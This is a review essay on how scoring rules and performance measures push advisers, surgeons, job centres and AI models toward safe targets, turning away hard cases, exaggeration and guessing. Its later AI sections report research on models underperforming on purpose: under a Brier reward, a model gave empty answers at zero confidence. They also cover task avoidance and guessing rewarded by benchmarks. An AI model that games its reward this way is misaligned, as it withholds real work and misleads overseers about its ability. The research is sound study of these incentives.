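Yaniv and Foster point out that an adviser gets immediate credit for being informative, but gets credit for being right only later. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, measured both reactions. They showed 250 Americans two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano. Both geologists thought 30 km most likely, but one gave a range of 25–35 km and the other 5–55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of respondents found the first geologist more certain, and 87% thought he used the more advanced models. Those who then learned that the lava had travelled 45 km rated how correct each forecast was, from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). The narrow forecast averaged 3.2 and the wide one 5.3.

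The effect remained when geologists stated their confidence in each range. In a second experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach 4–7 km from the river, and another gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. The same beliefs could produce both forecasts, and a 50% range should miss half the time. When the flood fell outside the narrow range but inside the wide one, respondents still rated the narrow forecast 3.2 and the wide one 6.1.

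This seems to contradict the United Nations study, where people also knew the truth and preferred the narrow range. The difference probably comes from the question, since Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was. The size of the miss can't explain it, because in both cases the truth lay beyond the narrow range by about the width of that range. The wide range was also more extreme in the United Nations study, at 25 times the width of the narrow one compared with 5 times for the lava. An evaluator who asks "was this correct?" therefore rewards wide ranges more than one who asks "was this useful?", even if both wait for the outcome.

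An adviser can reduce the conflict between safe and valuable advice by giving a best guess with a range. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 experiments with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurately predicting sports results, Covid deaths or other people's survey answers. Each participant made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range around it. In all but one experiment, participants followed the advice more when it came with the range, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. An earlier set of experiments, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not dislike those who gave ranges. Advisers who are rated immediately therefore need not lose approval by giving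 a reasonable range. They are more likely to lose it by giving a range too wide to help, as an adviser scored only on being right would do.

### Words that fit almost any outcome

A vague promise may lack the definite limits that even a wide range has. Suppose the adviser tells the baker that she "will see an improvement". Revenue, profit, customer numbers, online reviews and staff turnover could all count. If each has an even chance of improving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will improve is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers this chance, but the adviser can always look for an improvement in other measures.

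In a 1953 lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1962) accused soothsayers of making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. An evaluator can prevent such vagueness by fixing the measure, date and threshold in advance.

Saying that a lake "can" rise by 60 cm sounds precise, but strictly no outcome could refute it. In another experiment by Teigen and colleagues, students read that a lake would rise by 20–60 cm. They filled in what one expert would call the "most likely" rise and what another would say the water "can" rise by. The most common answers were 40 cm and 60 cm respectively. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, the students who had given those answers rated the "most likely" statement 4.2 out of 7 and the "can" statement 5.7. Even when the lake rose by only 40 cm, "can rise by 60 cm" scored 4.6, above the middle of the scale.

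The baker's adviser could use the same wording and say that revenue "could rise by 30%". The figure makes the advice sound informative when the baker first hears it, and she can't call the claim false a year later, whatever her revenue is. Rating the advice immediately and checking the outcome later would therefore not be enough to discourage such claims. The evaluator would also have to refuse credit for claims that no result could contradict.

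### Models that set their own tasks

Developers of AI systems face the problem of low targets in self-play, where a model creates the tasks it trains on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one language model play two roles, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes small programming puzzles. For example, it may supply a program and an input, and the solver has to work out the output. A computer runs the program to check the answer. The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the proposer shared that reward, it would do best by writing puzzles so easy that the solver always got them right.

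Zhao and colleagues therefore give the proposer a different reward. The solver attempts each puzzle several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer earns no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. This rule also discourages a kind of vagueness. Some puzzles give the solver a program and an output and ask for an input that produces that output. If the program returns the same output for every input, any answer is correct, so the proposer earns no reward.

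Zhao and colleagues say that the reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but among puzzles that the solver gets right at least once, the formula pays most for the hardest. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5. The proposer can't count on exactly one success, however, and a very hard puzzle will often produce none. If the solver has a chance p of success on each of n independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

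(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this reward is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it is highest at about 6%, so the puzzle with the highest reward gets harder as the solver makes more attempts. Puzzles with the same chances of success as the three claims about the bakery, 90%, 60% and 25%, would get rewards of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.65 with eight attempts. A success-rate reward would rank them in the opposite order.

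Zhao and colleagues report that training on self-made puzzles raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the proposer's reward suits training better than advice. In training, difficulty is a reasonable stand-in for value because the solver can learn from a puzzle it sometimes fails. Being likely to miss a target doesn't make it worth more to the baker. An adviser with the proposer's reward would set targets that she missed about three times in four, whether or not reaching them would do her any good.

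## Turning away hard cases

An adviser who cannot lower the target can still raise her success rate by choosing her clients. Suppose 100 small businesses ask the baker's adviser which bank to approach for a loan. Sixty of them have steady profits, and the bank she recommends will accept each with a probability of 95%. The other 40 are new or have had a bad year, and their chance is 50%. If she advises everyone, she can expect

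60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.50 = 57 + 20 = 77 loans

Her success rate is then 77%. If she declines the 40 hard cases, the rate rises to 95%, although her advice is no better and she can expect 20 fewer successes.

Whether she gains by declining hard cases depends on how the evaluator rewards success. If she earns a fixed amount per success and has time for everyone, she earns 77 by advising them all and only 57 by being selective, so she has no reason to refuse anyone. She does have a reason if her time is limited and more easy clients are waiting, or if a failure costs her more than a success earns. She also has one if the evaluator judges her by the share of her clients who succeed, because she can raise that share by dropping anyone whose chance is below her current average. Once the hard cases are gone, even a client with a 90% chance lowers her success rate. Unless the evaluator sets a minimum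 caseload, she does best by advising only the safest client.

How much the users lose depends on how many of the people she turns away get a loan without her. The figure of 20 applies if none of them do, while the table covers the case in which some clients would have succeeded alone.

| Clients | Success with her advice | Success without it | Loans her advice adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy cases | 95% | 90% | 3 |
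| 40 hard cases | 50% | 20% | 12 |

On these figures, turning away the hard cases means 12 fewer loans rather than 20, but those 12 are four-fifths of the good she could have done.

### Surgeons with published death rates

The best-known evidence comes from heart surgery in the United States. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Surgeons carry out the treatment they recommend, so their records partly reflect their skill. But like the loan adviser, they have some choice over which patients they take on.

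Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for signs of selection in 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They compared the change in the two states with the change elsewhere, so that national trends would cancel out. They also followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A hospital can choose whom to operate on but has little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so this group includes patients surgeons turned away.

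Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients already were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. This measure fell by about 4–5% among bypass patients, relative to other states, but did not fall among heart attack patients as a whole. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations all went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

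The patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse. Their heart failure readmission rate rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by nearly half a point, on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

When Dranove and colleagues analysed only the patients who had a bypass, as earlier studies had done, they found that deaths within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. Results for completed operations improved while the sicker heart attack patients did worse, so an evaluator who saw only the operations would have concluded that the policy was working.

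The size of the harm is less certain than the shift in who had surgery. Bypass rates among the sicker patients barely changed in the main analysis. These patients did receive fewer angioplasties, which widen a blocked artery from inside, but that alone may not explain so much extra heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also became more cautious in ways they could not measure. One benefit they found was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Their data end within four years of the first reports, so they cannot rule out larger benefits later.

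Other studies found less avoidance, or none. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) also used Medicare data. If New York's surgeons were refusing risky patients, more of those patients should have gone to other states for surgery. But the share of elderly New Yorkers who had their bypass elsewhere fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide, even though New York's patients were becoming riskier to operate on. However, the study stops in 1992, the year New York first published individual surgeons' results.

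*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999, using clinical records that cover about 40 conditions. In the year after the state named a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital performed about five fewer bypasses a month, a fall of roughly 10%. The fall was among lower-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients didn't change. This looks more like patients or their doctors avoiding a bad hospital than a hospital avoiding difficult patients. Risk-adjusted mortality at these hospitals then fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8%, although some of that fall may be a return to normal after a bad run.

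Cutler and colleagues compare hospitals within New York, so their method would not detect a general increase in caution across the state. Dranove and colleagues compare states, so they could detect such an increase, but they could also mistake some other change in New York and Pennsylvania for an effect of the reports. To check for this, they compare the two states with only their neighbours and, separately, allow for a different underlying trend. They still find a shift towards healthier patients in both checks.

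Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, separated surgeons' choices from patients' choices by studying a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's surgeons already had a reason to protect their results but patients could not yet see the reports. If surgeons had turned away risky patients or become better at operating, mortality among bypass patients should have fallen. It fell by only 0.05 percentage points, and Chen and Meinecke conclude that neither happened. Their test covers only the start of the scheme, before most of the period in which Dranove and colleagues looked for an effect in Pennsylvania.

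Surgeons have reported avoiding risky patients. Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the reports. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said that severely ill patients had become harder to place. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), describes another survey, in which two-thirds of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for torn-aorta operations. Since the risk is the same, the difference suggests that the published score caused the surgeons' reluctance. These surveys rely on doctors' own accounts, so they don't measure how many patients went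 without surgery.

Leivaditis and colleagues call risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended effect of public reporting. They report that risk aversion decreased where the published figures left out heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Their narrative review did not formally assess bias, so it does not settle the dispute over the earlier studies. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in cardiogenic shock were less likely to receive a mechanical pump, and more likely to die in hospital, in states with public reporting. But the difference in deaths was not significant among patients whose shock followed a heart attack.

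Some surgeons, then, probably avoided some risky patients, but it is unclear how many patients this harmed. Publishing the results may also have improved surgery. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, but the studies differ too much to support a firm conclusion.

### Transplants and the patients left waiting

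A transplant programme has a similar choice, and the people it turns down often have no good alternative. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year with a transplant and a 50% chance without one. The transplant would help her greatly. But if 92% of the programme's other transplant patients survive the year, operating on her lowers its expected survival rate.

American regulators have required public reports on each transplant programme's survival rates since 1991. *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs* notes that one-year survival after a liver transplant rose from about 82% in 1992 to 92% in 2020. The paper does not show that the reports caused the rise, and surgery and drugs also improved in that time. By 2020, 95% of programmes were within 7% of the average, so the measure did little to separate good programmes from bad. It also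 did not count using imperfect organs to treat more people, or looking after patients who were still waiting.

The transplant researcher Jesse Schold and his colleagues found that American kidney programmes with poor ratings later performed fewer transplants and removed more patients from their waiting lists. Both changes are consistent with programmes avoiding hard cases to protect their ratings, but a struggling programme might have good medical reasons for them.

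In July 2022, the national transplant network replaced its one-year measure with two separate ones, which track whether the transplanted organ survives the first 90 days and, if so, whether it survives the rest of the year (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics*). Both measures still leave out anyone who never receives a transplant. As part of a wider reform, the network addresses this gap by also tracking how often programmes accept the organs they are offered and how many patients die before a transplant.

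The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* recommends that centres record every death on the waiting list and every removal from it, and that evaluators consider a centre's ability to accept higher-risk patients. It also favours judging results by intention to treat, counting everyone the centre planned to treat, including those who never reached surgery. A centre could then no longer improve its figures by dropping a patient from the list, though it could still refuse to list her in the first place. The statement warns that publishing the figures should not stop centres from listing everyone who qualifies.

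### Job centres and people who would have found work anyway

Under a 1982 US law, local job-training centres earned bonuses based on how many trainees had jobs when they finished and how much those jobs paid. Critics expected the centres to enrol people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) models this incentive and tests whether it did any harm.

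Their data came from an experiment that randomly assigned applicants at 16 of the more than 600 centres to receive training or not, so the difference between the two groups shows what the training added. Heckman and colleagues found that trainees' jobs and wages soon after the programme did not predict how much it helped them in the long run. In some cases the relationship was negative, so a centre could earn a bonus by moving away from the most useful training. One possible reason is that training can lead people into further education, which Heckman and colleagues note may lower their earnings at first and raise them later.

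However, they found little evidence that cream skimming made the programme less efficient, and it may have helped slightly. Choosing easy cases reduces efficiency only if the people left out would have gained more. In the loan example, the hard cases gain 30 percentage points from advice and the easy cases gain 5. If those gains were reversed, an adviser who took only the easy cases would be making the best use of her time, although others might still object that she was neglecting the worst off.

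At one centre with records of everyone who applied over two years, case workers favoured the least employable applicants, which suggests that a wish to help those in most need can outweigh a bonus. But Heckman and colleagues cite evidence that centres made decisions about enrolling people, placing them in jobs and ending their training in ways that would maximise measured performance. A centre can improve its figures without turning anyone down, for example by waiting until a trainee has a job before recording that she has finished.

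### Adjusting for difficulty

The standard response is to compare each adviser's results with what an average adviser would achieve on the same cases. For heart surgery, New York estimates each patient's risk of dying from their medical history, then compares a hospital's actual deaths with the number expected from those risks. In the loan example, the evaluator could expect 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones to succeed, and score the adviser on her actual successes minus her expected ones. At those rates, an adviser who took everyone would average 77 successes against an expected 77, and one who took only the easy cases would average 57 against an expected 57. Both would score 0 on average, so refusing the hard cases no longer raises the adviser's score.

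This works only if the adviser knows no more about the cases than the evaluator does. Suppose that half of the 40 hard cases have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. The evaluator cannot tell them apart and scores them all against 50%, but the adviser can after a short conversation. She gains 0.2 on average from each of the better cases and loses 0.2 on average from each of the worse ones, so she takes only the better ones.

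| Clients she takes | Expected successes | Benchmark | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 77 | 77 | 0 |
| Easy cases only | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Easy cases and the better hard cases | 71 | 67 | +4 |

She now appears better than average because she turned away 20 people, six of whom would have got a loan. The problem gets worse if other advisers do the same and the evaluator updates the benchmark from the cases they accept, because the expected success rate for hard cases then rises to 70%. An adviser who still takes everyone has the same 77 successes as before, but the benchmark is now 57 + 28 = 85, so her score falls to −8.

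Doctors are often in this adviser's position. Dranove and colleagues point out that a database may record that a patient has diabetes or heart failure but not how severe it is, which the surgeon can judge from examining her. More detailed records would include more of what the surgeon knows, but are unlikely to include all of it.

Advisers can have reason to avoid hard cases even when the benchmark is perfectly accurate, because the results of hard cases vary more. Suppose an adviser has 40 clients and the evaluator dismisses anyone who falls at least five successes short of the benchmark. If every client has a 95% chance of success, she will be dismissed through bad luck alone about 0.3% of the time. If every client has a 50% chance, the figure is about 8%. Dranove and colleagues make the same point about surgeons, who can be hurt more by a few unlucky deaths than they are helped by a few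 unlikely survivals, especially when the score is based on a small number of operations.

Weak surgeons may have a particular reason to prefer healthy patients. Suppose a good surgeon succeeds in 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while a weak surgeon succeeds in 97% and 60%. An evaluator who saw only easy cases would need a very large number of operations to tell them apart. The weak surgeon can therefore avoid being identified by turning away hard cases, even if the evaluator adjusts correctly for difficulty. The patients turned away benefit if the better surgeon then treats them, but are worse off if nobody does.

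An evaluator can also leave the hardest cases out of the score, as some reporting schemes did with cardiogenic shock. Doctors then have less reason to refuse these patients, but the score no longer measures how well doctors treat them. Or the evaluator can assign cases to advisers and count every refusal as a failure. The loan adviser would then score 77 out of 100 for advising everyone and 57 for taking only the easy cases. But she would also have a reason to take cases she ought to refuse, such as a business that the loan would ruin.

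### AI models that choose their tasks

A language model that can decline a task could raise its success rate in the same way as the loan adviser, but it would need to know in advance which tasks it is likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by asking models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from the ones they could not.

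In a second experiment, the models had to act on these estimates. Each model was offered nine programming tasks, one after another, and could see the results of the earlier ones. It earned $1 if it accepted a task and solved it, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. They repeated the sequence 512 times. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer.

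Only some models learned from failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer jobs, not by getting much better at predicting which ones they could do. Their decisions were consistent with their own estimates of their chances of success once Barkan and colleagues allowed for some aversion to risk, but those estimates were too high.

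Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two errors partly cancelled out, because overconfidence led it to accept too many jobs and risk aversion led it to accept fewer. A later model with accurate estimates and the same risk aversion would probably turn down some jobs worth taking. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, so current systems may behave differently.

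A model that can rank cases by difficulty can pick out the easy ones, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' estimates of individual risks were usually poorly calibrated, but that in many tasks the models were more accurate when their estimates were more extreme. A developer could therefore use the estimates to decide when a model should abstain. Asking a model to rate its own skill from a description of the task was less reliable.

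Declining a task is useful abstention if the user is better off when the model declines, and avoidance if the user would have been better off with an attempt. Let p be the chance of success, g the user's gain from a success, l her loss from a failure, and w what she gets if the model declines. The model should attempt the task when

p × g − (1 − p) × l > w

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, g and l are both $1 and w is 0, so a model should accept any job with a better than even chance of success. The same rule maximizes the model's own profit, so the experiment rewards it for turning down bad jobs and gives it no reason to avoid a job worth taking.

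Suppose a loan is worth $10,000 to a client, a failed application costs her $500 in time and fees, and she gets nothing without advice. She should apply if her chance of success is above about 5%. But a loan adviser with a 95% success rate protects it by refusing anyone whose chance is lower than 95%, and each refusal of a client whose chance is between about 5% and 95% is avoidance.

Neither study tests whether a language model would behave this way. A direct test would reward a model for the share of accepted tasks it completes, let it decline any task, and measure what users lost when it declined. The nearest example so far is Cursor's Composer, which avoided risky edits by asking questions. Some of those questions may have been useful, and Cursor's account does not measure how often users would have been better off with an edit.

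## Why honest uncertainty costs the adviser points

An adviser who has doubts can decline the case, or give the advice and admit the doubts. The baker's adviser could recommend the second shop but say that it has only a 30% chance of success, letting the baker decide whether to take the risk. Whether the adviser gains or loses by saying this depends on how the stated probability is scored.

A success-rate reward ignores the adviser's stated chance of success, so the adviser earns the same whether that chance was 30% or 90%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about language models trained only to give correct answers. Their reward doesn't depend on their confidence, so it doesn't make them less confident when they are wrong.

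Honesty can reduce the adviser's reward once the stated chance of success affects whether the baker follows the advice. Suppose she has no other plans and knows that the shop would earn $150,000 if it succeeded and lose $20,000 if it failed. She will open it if she hears that the chance of success is at least 12%, because she would then expect to gain on average. The adviser believes the chance is only 5%, and earns nothing unless she opens the shop. If the adviser says 5%, she won't open it, and the adviser gets no reward. If the adviser says 30%, she will open it, which gives the adviser an expected reward of 0.05 but loses the baker $11,500 on average. Exaggerating raises the adviser's expected reward however small the real chance is, because the adviser loses nothing if the shop fails.

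An evaluator with records of many clients could compare the stated chances with the results and notice the exaggeration. A success rate doesn't include the stated chances, so it can't reveal the exaggeration.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incentive in the tests developers use to compare language models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from saying it doesn't know, so it scores best on average by always guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

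Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten popular benchmarks score uncertainty. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Of two models with the same knowledge, one that guesses will therefore tend to rank higher than one that answers "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

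Grading is only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. They trace many of the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In their account, grading explains why further training doesn't teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. They support this with the mathematics of incentives and their survey of benchmarks, but they do not train a model under different grading to see whether it guesses less.

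Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9 points. Some exams for people already subtract points for wrong answers, including India's JEE, and the American SAT used to.

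This is the same comparison that separates useful abstention from avoidance, except that the threshold need not reflect what the user stands to gain or lose. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for an error should ideally match its likely harm, but that this harm varies too much between problems and users for that to be practical. Their framework also treats all errors as equally serious, as they acknowledge, so a wrong birthday would lose as many points as a ruinous business plan.

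### Honest forecasts of predictable outcomes

A threshold shows only whether the adviser's confidence is above or below a set level. Under a proper scoring rule, the adviser instead gives a probability that the recommended option will succeed, and does best by giving it honestly. But the adviser, like the school counsellor, still gains by recommending an option whose result is easy to predict.

The quadratic score makes this easy to calculate. It is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she gave. For a yes-or-no event, it is just the Brier score doubled, plus 1. If the forecaster honestly reports probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her expected score is

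Σ pᵢ × 2pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = Σ pᵢ²

The baker's three options therefore give the following scores:

Safe: 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Middle: 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52

Bold: 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58

The adviser still recommends Safe, as under a success-rate reward, but now ranks Bold above Middle. This is because Bold will probably fail, and a probable failure is easier to predict than a result close to even odds.

An option that is almost certain to fail gives the adviser an even higher expected score. Suppose the baker could open a stall in a nearly deserted village, with a 1% chance of earning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $20,000. An honest forecast for the stall has an expected score of 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, which is more than the adviser can get from Safe.

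In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a certain bad outcome scores 1 and a good action with m equally likely outcomes scores 1/m. The adviser's preference therefore also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the outcomes. Suppose an expansion is sure to make a profit of between $50,000 and $150,000. If the evaluator asks only whether it will make a profit, an honest forecast scores 1. If the evaluator divides the range into ten equally likely bands and asks for a probability for each, the expected score falls to 0.1. A plan that is certain to lose exactly $5,000 scores 1 either way, so asking for a more detailed forecast can make the adviser's recommendation worse.

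Choosing another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Hudson notes that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme.

### Lying about the option that nobody tries

The baker would ignore a recommendation to open the village stall if it came with an honest forecast of 1%. She could protect herself further by asking for a forecast for every option and then choosing for herself. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this arrangement for a user who takes the option with the highest reported chance of success.

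In their example, which Hudson also uses, option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. The adviser receives a logarithmic score, here 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. If the adviser is honest about both options, the user takes A, and the expected score is

1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70

Suppose the adviser instead reports a 20% chance for A and an honest 25% for B. The user takes B, and the expected score rises to

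1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ 0.756

The lie halves the user's chance of success, but the adviser loses no points for it. The user never tries A, so the evaluator never scores the adviser's forecast for A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that every symmetric scoring rule has this flaw. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 70% earns as much after a success as a forecast of 30% earns after a failure. The Brier, quadratic and logarithmic scores are all symmetric. Hudson explains that such rules are attractive because the evaluator doesn't have to specify which outcomes are better, which can be very hard when there are many.

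Suppose an option can only succeed or fail. Under a symmetric scoring rule, a forecast of 50% earns the same amount, k, in either case, so an honest adviser earns k when the user takes an option with a 50% chance of success. If the user takes an option with a 25% chance instead, the adviser could still earn k by forecasting 50%. A rule that makes honesty the single best policy must therefore award more than k on average for the honest forecast of 25%. This means the adviser earns more on average when the user takes the 25% option, and can get her to take it just by reporting a chance below 25% for the better one.

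The proof does not apply to a flat fee, which pays k whatever the adviser says, but such a fee gives the adviser no reason to forecast carefully. The theorem also assumes a single adviser and a user who always takes the option with the best report. Competing forecasters or a user who sometimes chooses at random can change the result.

### A rule that pays extra for success

Othman and Sandholm's own solution is to give up symmetry. When the user takes an option with a stated chance q, the adviser receives

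1 − (1 − q)² after a success

−q² after a failure

If the true chance is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

An adviser who states q instead of the honest figure p lowers their expected score by (q − p)², so stating p is best. Their expected score is then p², which is higher for options that are more likely to succeed. In the example, the adviser can expect 0.25 if the user takes A and 0.0625 if she takes B, and no longer has a reason to lie about A.

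The rule is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. With a smaller bonus, an honest adviser would sometimes prefer an option that is certain to fail over one that might succeed. If the bonus were 0.5, the adviser would expect a score of p² − 0.5p, where p is the option's chance of success. That is −0.0625 for an option with a 25% chance of success and 0 for one that is certain to fail.

Even with the full bonus, the adviser can gain by exaggerating if the baker might do nothing. She will open the second shop if she hears a figure of at least 12%. The adviser's expected reward is q × (2p − q), which is positive as long as the stated chance, q, is less than twice the real chance, p. An adviser who believes the chance is 5% would therefore lose by saying 12%. One who believes it is 8% would gain slightly by saying 12%, although the baker would then lose $6,400 on average. This is much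 better than the success-rate reward, which put no limit on exaggeration, but it guarantees honesty only if the user is going to take one of the options anyway.

### Training language models with the same rule

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to train language models. The model answers a question and states a confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. So a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², as in Othman and Sandholm's rule. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

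They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two different paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also trained a separate copy of the model on mathematics problems. The table compares their combined reward with the usual reward for correctness alone. Calibration error runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

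| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness alone stated 90–100% confidence in almost every answer, although more than a third of its answers were wrong. The combined reward nearly eliminated this overconfidence and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of question, where Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high. But on those questions, training for correctness alone raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward halved it.

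Some of the improvement could have come from the instructions to the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving similar instructions to the model trained for correctness alone. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the effect came from the reward. The method also worked on two other models, reducing the error from 0.38 under the correctness reward to 0.09 for OLMo-2, and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

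### Models that fail on purpose

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier score without the bonus for correct answers. They took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and applied the score to everything it wrote. Its accuracy fell to zero. As in the village stall example, the model learned to make its results predictable by always failing. It gave empty or trivial answers and stated a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score every time because the answers were wrong.

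A bonus doesn't always prevent this. The logarithmic score has no limit on how much it penalizes a confident error, and Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correctness can fully offset it. With a bonus of 1 and natural logarithms, an honest answer with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)

An honest attempt has a negative expected score whenever p, the chance that the answer is correct, is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so it beats an honest attempt on hard questions.

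To test whether a model would learn to fail on purpose, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five possible outcomes. The model saw up to five previous draws and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier-based reward, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. But when they used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, the model still tried to answer and reached 59.5% accuracy. A model may therefore not learn to fail on purpose even when the reward favors it, and they suggest that the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model.

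In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that such failures can also occur on practical datasets, where the model gives up on some questions. They find that two conditions together rule this out in theory: honesty must be the best policy, and the reward for an honest answer must rise with the chance that the answer is right. The Brier score with a bonus of 1 meets the second condition, but the Brier score alone does not, nor does the logarithmic score with or without a bonus.

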